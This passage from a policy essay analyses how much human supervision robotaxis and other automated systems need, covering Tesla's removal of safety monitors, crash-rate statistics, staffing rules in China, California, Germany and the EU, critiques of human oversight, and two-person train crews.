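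Tesla reduced its use of monitors gradually. By late July, passengers had travelled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors in August. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on September 3, and that by then most of its service outside the San Francisco Bay Area had no monitors. California still requires them.

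*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla gave investors those figures in July. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July in Tesla's reports to NHTSA, so "notable" must exclude some crashes. They may have been minor or other drivers' fault. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the two reported between mid-June and mid-July, in which human drivers hit a stationary Tesla with no passengers. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* instead attributes the low crash numbers in June to very few of the cars being in use.

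Crashes then rose, with nine in August and six in September, making 24 since May, but mileage rose faster. Tesla's driverless cars covered about 380,000 miles up to late July and roughly 1.6 million more by the end of September. That is about 24 crashes per million miles in the earlier period and nine in the later one. The numbers are small and the mileage is rounded, but they point to improvement rather than the decline in safety that Motorhead sees in the higher crash counts.

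It is harder to tell whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Over the whole period they had about 12 crashes per million miles, while human drivers report 4.06 per million miles to the police. Tesla's cars did worse if people would have reported more than about a third of their crashes to the police. IIHS put that share at 22% for automated cars up to 2024, but companies then had to report even trivial scrapes. NHTSA has since raised the damage threshold for company reports, so the share is probably higher for Tesla in 2026. Tesla could help settle the question by publishing its mileage by city and full descriptions of its crashes.

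On December 2 Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether these included miles driven with monitors or during testing before the paid service began. Until Tesla clarifies this, nobody should divide its driverless crashes by that number. Doing so with September's total would make the crash rate look five times lower.

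Motorhead found that a remote driver, not the software, was controlling the car in five of the crashes, three of them since the withdrawal began. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the person took over. Passengers depend on both the software and the remote drivers, so an account of the service's safety has to include these crashes, even though an account of the software's safety can leave them out.

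Tesla has also made it harder to put monitors back. Its Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September, has no steering wheel or pedals. If it turned out to need a person who could steer, Tesla would have to stop using it or refit it. NHTSA said the day after passenger service began that it was evaluating the rollout, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in two months. Four happened in driverless service, at about five miles an hour or less, and the two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

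### A procedure for stepping down

Before removing monitors, a company should work out how many of their corrections prevented harm. Suppose its cars drive three million miles with monitors, who take control 20,000 times. Engineers replay each takeover in a simulator and find three that each prevented an injury crash. The monitors also failed to prevent one injury crash. Without monitors, there would have been four injury crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles.

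Four crashes is a small number, so the company has to allow for luck. With 95% confidence, four observed crashes are consistent with a true average of up to 9.2 in the same distance, or 3.1 per million miles. This is below the human rate of 3.77, so the company could go ahead. With six crashes, the limit would be 3.9 per million miles, and the company would have to keep testing.

A simulator can't show for certain whether a pedestrian would have jumped out of the way, so someone with no stake in the launch should judge the close cases and count doubtful ones as injuries.

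Once the monitors have gone, nobody sees silent errors as they happen. The company can review recordings from a random sample of trips for mistakes that usually do no damage, such as passing a stopped school bus. Reviewing one hour in 100 at normal speed takes one reviewer for every 100 moving cars, which at $40 an hour adds 40 cents per car-hour. The company could also keep monitors in a randomly chosen tenth of the cars for a while, on the same routes as the others. Tesla had cars with and without monitors for months, but they often worked in different places, so it is hard to judge the monitors' effect by comparing them.

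The company should also decide in advance which results would lead it to bring the monitors back. For example, it might recall them as soon as the cars have had six injury crashes, if that happens within the first million driverless miles. If the cars' true rate is two injury crashes per million miles, there is less than a 2% chance of recalling the monitors by mistake. If the rate is eight, about twice the human rate, there is an 81% chance of recalling them. Some events should be enough on their own, such as a car driving on after hitting someone.

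The rule should count every injury crash, whoever was at fault. A driver who hits a stationary robotaxi is usually to blame, but the robotaxi may have stopped where nobody expected it to. If a company decides afterwards which crashes count, it can find a reason to exclude almost any of them.

The fleet should stay small until the results are in. Tesla's slow start was defensible because, even if its cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, the expected number of deaths over 380,000 miles would have been only 0.04. Its later growth is harder to defend. James reports that unsupervised mileage was increasing by a double-digit percentage each week, and at 10% a week it doubles in just over seven weeks. Motorhead's late-November crash count only went up to September, so outsiders were judging a much smaller service than the one then on the roads.

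Reducing supervision also becomes harder to reverse as the fleet grows. A company can easily put monitors back in 20 cars, but a fleet of 1,000 would need 1,000 monitors on every shift. A large company can realistically only park the cars or limit them to easier roads, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways.

A remote team is easier to reduce gradually. The company can run some randomly chosen shifts with fewer assistants, compare waiting times and wrong answers with those on normal shifts, and bring people back the same day if either gets worse. Throughout the trial, it should keep enough people on call for a surge, since a few ordinary shifts won't include a blackout.

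### The cost of moving too early or too late

Waiting for near-certainty could lead to avoidable deaths if the cars are already safer than people. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), cars released early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash caused by unready technology could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry.

Waymo's figures give an idea of the harm caused by delay. If every mile its cars drove replaced a mile by a human driver, they prevented about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. That estimate is too high, because the cars drive many of those miles empty. If only half the miles replaced human driving, they prevented about 1.2 per million. At four million miles a week, a year without the service would therefore mean roughly 250 to 640 more injury crashes.

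A small trial risks far less than a wide rollout. If driverless cars turned out to have twice the human rate of injury crashes, a million miles of driving would add about four such crashes. This favours starting a limited trial once the evidence from monitored driving is good, and requiring much stronger evidence before expanding it. However, a bad trial can do damage beyond the injuries counted here. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road after one of them dragged a pedestrian, which ended whatever benefit the others were providing.

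A robotaxi service can carry passengers while keeping a monitor in each car for another year. But a monitor costs about as much as a driver, at least $1.50 a mile on the earlier assumptions, so the service would stay small and replace little human driving. Waymo's whole remote team costs about 9 cents a mile. Doubling the number of cars per assistant would save less than 5 cents a mile, so the company loses little by waiting for good evidence that the smaller team can handle the work.

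## Setting minimum staffing and deciding who answers for failures

A company that cuts its remote team too far saves a few cents a mile, while passengers, other road users and people waiting for ambulances bear much of the risk. That gives governments a reason to set a minimum. They can specify the number of supervisors per machine, require a result such as responding within a set time, or impose a general duty to oversee the machine effectively.

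| Kind of rule | Cost in labour | What it protects | How a company can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Grows with the fleet, however good the software | Spare capacity for a surge | Give supervisors other work, or count people who can't do the job |
| Required result | Falls as the machines need less help | Whatever the regulator measures | Answer quickly without solving the problem |
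| General duty | Depends on how strictly regulators and courts apply it | In principle everything, including silent errors | Appoint an overseer with too little time, training or authority |

### One supervisor for every three cars

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis, and the city government must approve the arrangement. Buses must carry a driver or safety officer on board. Local authorities may add stricter requirements.

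Pony.ai's target of 30 cars per remote assistant is ten times the national figure. The company could meet both only if it also employed safety officers under another title, so either the cities have relaxed the limit or the two figures count different people. Shenzhen's revised law, which took effect in July 2026, opened the whole city to driverless taxis, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). Regulators elsewhere had briefly paused operations after the mass stoppage in March, though Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that the leading companies kept to their expansion targets.

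California nearly adopted the same number. As first drafted, SB 1246, a bill by state senator Dave Cortese, required one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis at all times. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) lists the bill's other requirements, including a technician at the scene within ten minutes of a crash and remote staff who lived in the United States and held a California driving licence.

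If that ratio had applied to Waymo's whole fleet in February 2026, the company would have needed 400 to 570 people on duty for the cars that were moving, instead of about 70. At $30 an hour, remote assistance would have cost 50 to 71 cents a mile instead of 9. Waymo would still have used much less labour than a taxi company. A small operator might not have survived. In the French model, a ten-car service cost 17% more than one with drivers when each remote operator and each field worker covered three cars.

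*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, called the ratio arbitrary and objected that the bill treated advising a car and driving it as the same job. The ratio doesn't suit fleets of different sizes. In the earlier staffing examples, a 20-car fleet needed five supervisors on duty, while one for every three cars would require seven. A 10,000-car fleet needed 555, while the ratio would require more than 3,300.

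The ratio does better in a blackout. In the 1,000-car example, 68 supervisors fell far behind when the power failed. With 334, only about 3% of requests would have had to wait. But the company would have to employ roughly 1,400 more people, and its supervisors would be busy only 15% of the time on ordinary days.

Minneapolis has considered going further, with a proposed ordinance that would put a paid safety monitor in every driverless car (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). Waymo's crash record makes a permanent monitor hard to justify, but that record comes from cities with little snow, so a monitor for the first winter or two would be easier to defend.

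### From a ratio to response times

By June 2026 the Californian bill had changed, and the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) contains no ratio. The bill would require enough staff to respond "immediately" to all calls and incidents, and would let the state's motor vehicle department decide how quickly technicians should arrive. The industry had argued that arriving within ten minutes was impossible on remote highways, citing two exits on Interstate 40 that it said were 63 miles apart. These are exits 50 and 78, and California numbers its exits by mileage, so they are probably 28 miles apart. A technician driving that distance at 65 miles an hour would still take 26 minutes.

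Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from July 2028 it will require companies to send a technician when emergency officials ask for one, tell cities when an outage affects their cars, and report their response times every quarter. If a car blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, the company can be fined up to $10,000.

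These fines are small compared with the cost of staff. If Waymo had been fined the maximum for each of the 63 manual retrievals in the San Francisco blackout, it would have owed $630,000, less than the cost of staffing two remote posts for a year at $40 an hour. Answering nearly every request immediately in the blackout example would take 272 extra posts, or about $95 million a year. A company that considered only the fines would not hire them. It might instead improve its plan for parking the cars, which is cheaper and probably better.

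The 30 minutes also start only when officials ask for a technician. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes a highway patrol officer who took about half an hour to get into and move a car stranded near a grass fire in August 2025. If the officer doesn't ask for a technician in such a case, the company may owe nothing, even though a public employee has done its field work.

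California's motor vehicle department already has its own rules, and announced their approval in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California Assembly Transportation Committee calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. During the blackout, first responders once waited almost an hour.

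A time limit works best when it applies to a set percentage of calls, because no shared team can answer every request at once. A regulator could require an answer within 30 seconds for 99% of calls, with a separate standard for emergencies. It should also measure how long the car blocks traffic, as well as how long the call waits for an answer. Neither measure would detect a car that drives into a closed lane without requesting help.

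### Federal bills in the United States

When Senator Markey published the investigation described earlier, on March 31, 2026, he promised to introduce a bill on remote operators "soon". It would cover where they work, their qualifications, signal delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

Markey (2026) also asked NHTSA to investigate. He concedes that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard, so he objects more to secrecy and uneven standards than to the use of people. Two narrower bills exist. One, announced in January, would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The other, by Representative Kevin Mullin, would set national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7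 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

Congress could also override the states' rules. The version of the SELF DRIVE Act that the California Senate committee examined in April would have overridden all state and local laws on automated vehicles. If Congress did so without setting a federal standard for remote staff, companies could set their own.

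### General duties and Green's objection

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or switch the automation off. The supervisor has to react when the car signals but doesn't have to watch it continuously, and the law sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering or technical qualification. If that requirement added $20 an hour to a supervisor's pay, the extra cost would be $1 per car-hour with 20 cars per supervisor and almost $7 with three, so a country that requires highly qualified supervisors has a reason to let each one oversee more cars.

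The EU's AI Act is more general. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against trusting them too much, and overriding or stopping them. The EU has postponed the article's start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

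Article 14 sets a fixed number of human checkers only for systems that identify people from a distance by their face or another physical feature. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the amount of oversight has to suit the risk, so an employer could comply on paper by appointing one person to approve hundreds of decisions a day.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that they follow bad advice, override good advice and seldom improve the outcome. Margondai and colleagues likewise describe automatic acceptance of a program's output as the main way teams of people and AI fail, though most of the experiments they rely on used simpler programs than today's.

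Green's more serious claim is that having a person nominally in charge makes governments feel able to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. Suppose a machine makes ten serious errors per million hours, and a regulator approves it in the belief that its supervisors will catch 80% of them. If they catch only 30%, seven errors reach the public instead of the expected two. Without the supervisors, the regulator might have rejected the machine, and the public would have faced none of its errors.

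Human oversight sometimes works. In the Swedish screening trial, one radiologist with an AI program found more cancers than two without it, and remote assistants free stuck cars every day. Both systems direct people to the scans or situations that need them, whereas many of the policies Green criticises simply put a person at the end of the process. People may also deserve to have a human hear their appeal over a benefit or a prison sentence, even if the human is no more accurate than the program.

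These replies limit Green's argument but don't defeat it. Green would keep human oversight, but wants an agency to show that the system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before it adopts either, and then to let the public review the evidence. This condition is sensible for Article 14 too, so a company that relies on a checker should have to measure how many errors the checker catches.

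### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the machine. She suggests that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a panel light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Early accounts still stressed the operators' mistakes.

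The fatal Uber crash in Tempe partly supports the argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although investigators had also blamed the company.

But the operator was watching a television show, and a rule that excused this would make every safety monitor less useful. The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each party controls. Supervisors should answer for what they could reasonably have done, such as staying sober and looking at the road. The company should answer for the number of machines they supervise, the length of the shift, the quality of the alarms, and any lapses that occur because the job demanded attention nobody could have sustained.

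Draft rules from the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), come close to what Elish describes. Every test or trial vehicle in the Chinese city would need a driver monitoring it at all times, and the police would penalise that driver for traffic violations. The driver could be penalised even if the software ran a red light too quickly for them to react. The company would have to carry at least five million yuan of accident cover per vehicle, which could compensate victims even when the driver was punished.

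Since July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Germany and France divide liability differently. In Germany the vehicle's registered keeper must pay for most damage even if nobody was at fault, and must also insure the technical supervisor. Under a French ordinance of 2021, the manufacturer can be criminally liable if a fault in the driving system kills or injures someone while the system is in control. Remote operators can be criminally liable for their own interventions. The threat of prosecution should discourage recklessness, but it could also make operators slow to give advice, or quick to approve the car's proposed action so that the decision looks like the machine's.

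Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places more responsibility on companies. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and a service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. A company that gives regulators false safety information, or withholds safety information, commits a crime, and its senior managers may be guilty too. This offence would help regulators set staffing levels, because the people who know how often vehicles request help are usually managers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

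### What two-person train crews bought

American railways and unions have argued for years about whether a freight train needs a conductor as well as an engineer. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed requiring two people, while admitting that it had no conclusive data on whether one-person crews were less safe. It dropped the proposal in 2019, then adopted a similar rule in 2024, which railways challenged in court. Under the 2024 rule, a railway can ask for an exemption to use a smaller crew if it submits a risk assessment.

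Both sides have drawn arguments from accidents, but little proof. In 2013 an unattended oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Its only crew member had parked it with too few handbrakes set. Canada restricted one-person crews soon afterwards, but its investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster. A jury acquitted the driver and two colleagues of criminal negligence. The train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 had three people on board, but they could not see a wheel bearing overheating far behind them.

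The NTSB faced the same lack of data after an Amtrak train with one engineer in the cab derailed in Philadelphia in 2015, killing eight people. It noted that two-person crews also make mistakes together, and it asked the FRA to start recording how many people are in the cab when an accident happens. It found that automatic speed control would have prevented the derailment.

Better records might still not show whether one-person crews are less safe. Suppose trains with two people have a serious accident once every two million miles, and trains with one have 20% more accidents per mile. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 860 million miles with each kind of crew. American freight trains run roughly 400 million miles a year, nearly all with two people.

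The expected-loss test is more informative. If a conductor costs $60 an hour and a serious accident costs $10 million, the conductor has to prevent one such accident every 167,000 hours to justify the cost on safety grounds alone. At 25 miles an hour, that is one every 4.2 million miles, or about 95 a year across the country. Accidents that expensive are much rarer. Preventing smaller accidents would add to the benefit, but probably not enough to cover the conductor's cost.

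The rule has certainly protected jobs, but the evidence that it has prevented accidents is weak. Removing conductors wouldn't necessarily halve the labour, because they also walk along broken-down trains, set switches and clear blocked road crossings. Some railways have proposed using conductors for field response, with each one serving several trains from a truck.

### Jobs, costs and missing data

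Unions often argue for minimum staffing on grounds of both safety and jobs. When Governor Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human drivers in autonomous trucks, the head of California's labour federation called the trucks dangerous and said they would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). A union's safety claim can be true even if the union also wants to protect jobs, but that interest is a reason to ask whether it would accept an equally safe arrangement that employed fewer people.

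The evidence on whether SB 1246 was meant to protect public safety or jobs is mixed. Its sponsor, the service workers' union SEIU California, kept backing the bill after summaries of it stopped mentioning a staffing ratio, so jobs can't have been the union's only aim. But the June version required technicians to work either for the manufacturer or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians. The Assembly committee's staff called this "seemingly arbitrary" for public safety, since a small local tow company might arrive sooner, but noted that it would help create jobs.

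The rule on where remote staff work is also hard to justify on safety grounds. The assistant in the Austin school bus case was in Michigan. According to the summaries, the final law covers only remote drivers, so it wouldn't affect Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. That would also give companies a reason to call their remote staff assistants rather than drivers.

Companies have the opposite interest, because they save money on every post they leave empty. They are right that a fixed ratio ignores improvements in their software. But they refuse to say how often their cars need help, which leaves lawmakers with little to regulate except staffing levels.

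### Facts for a defensible minimum

A regulator that could require confidential reports would need to know:

- how often the machines ask for help and how long each request takes, hour by hour, including the longest cases;
- how long requests wait, and how long stopped machines block other people;
- how many machines one software fault, power cut or network failure could stop at once, and how many could park without help;
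- how often supervisors give wrong answers;
- what share of planted errors supervisors catch at the planned supervision ratio, if anyone relies on them to catch silent errors;
- how long field crews take to arrive in each district;
- how many people are on duty in each role, and what other work they do.

For the 1,000-car fleet used earlier, these facts would support a minimum of 68 remote posts on an ordinary day, if fewer than one request in 100 may wait. The company would also have to show that in a blackout it could either staff about 340 posts or have about 835 cars parked before they blocked the streets. Until it could do one or the other, the regulator could limit it to about 165 cars on the road. A newcomer with no record could start with one supervisor for every three cars and apply for a lower minimum once it had the data. For a fleet of 20, that starting ratio would require only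 two more posts than the company would need anyway.
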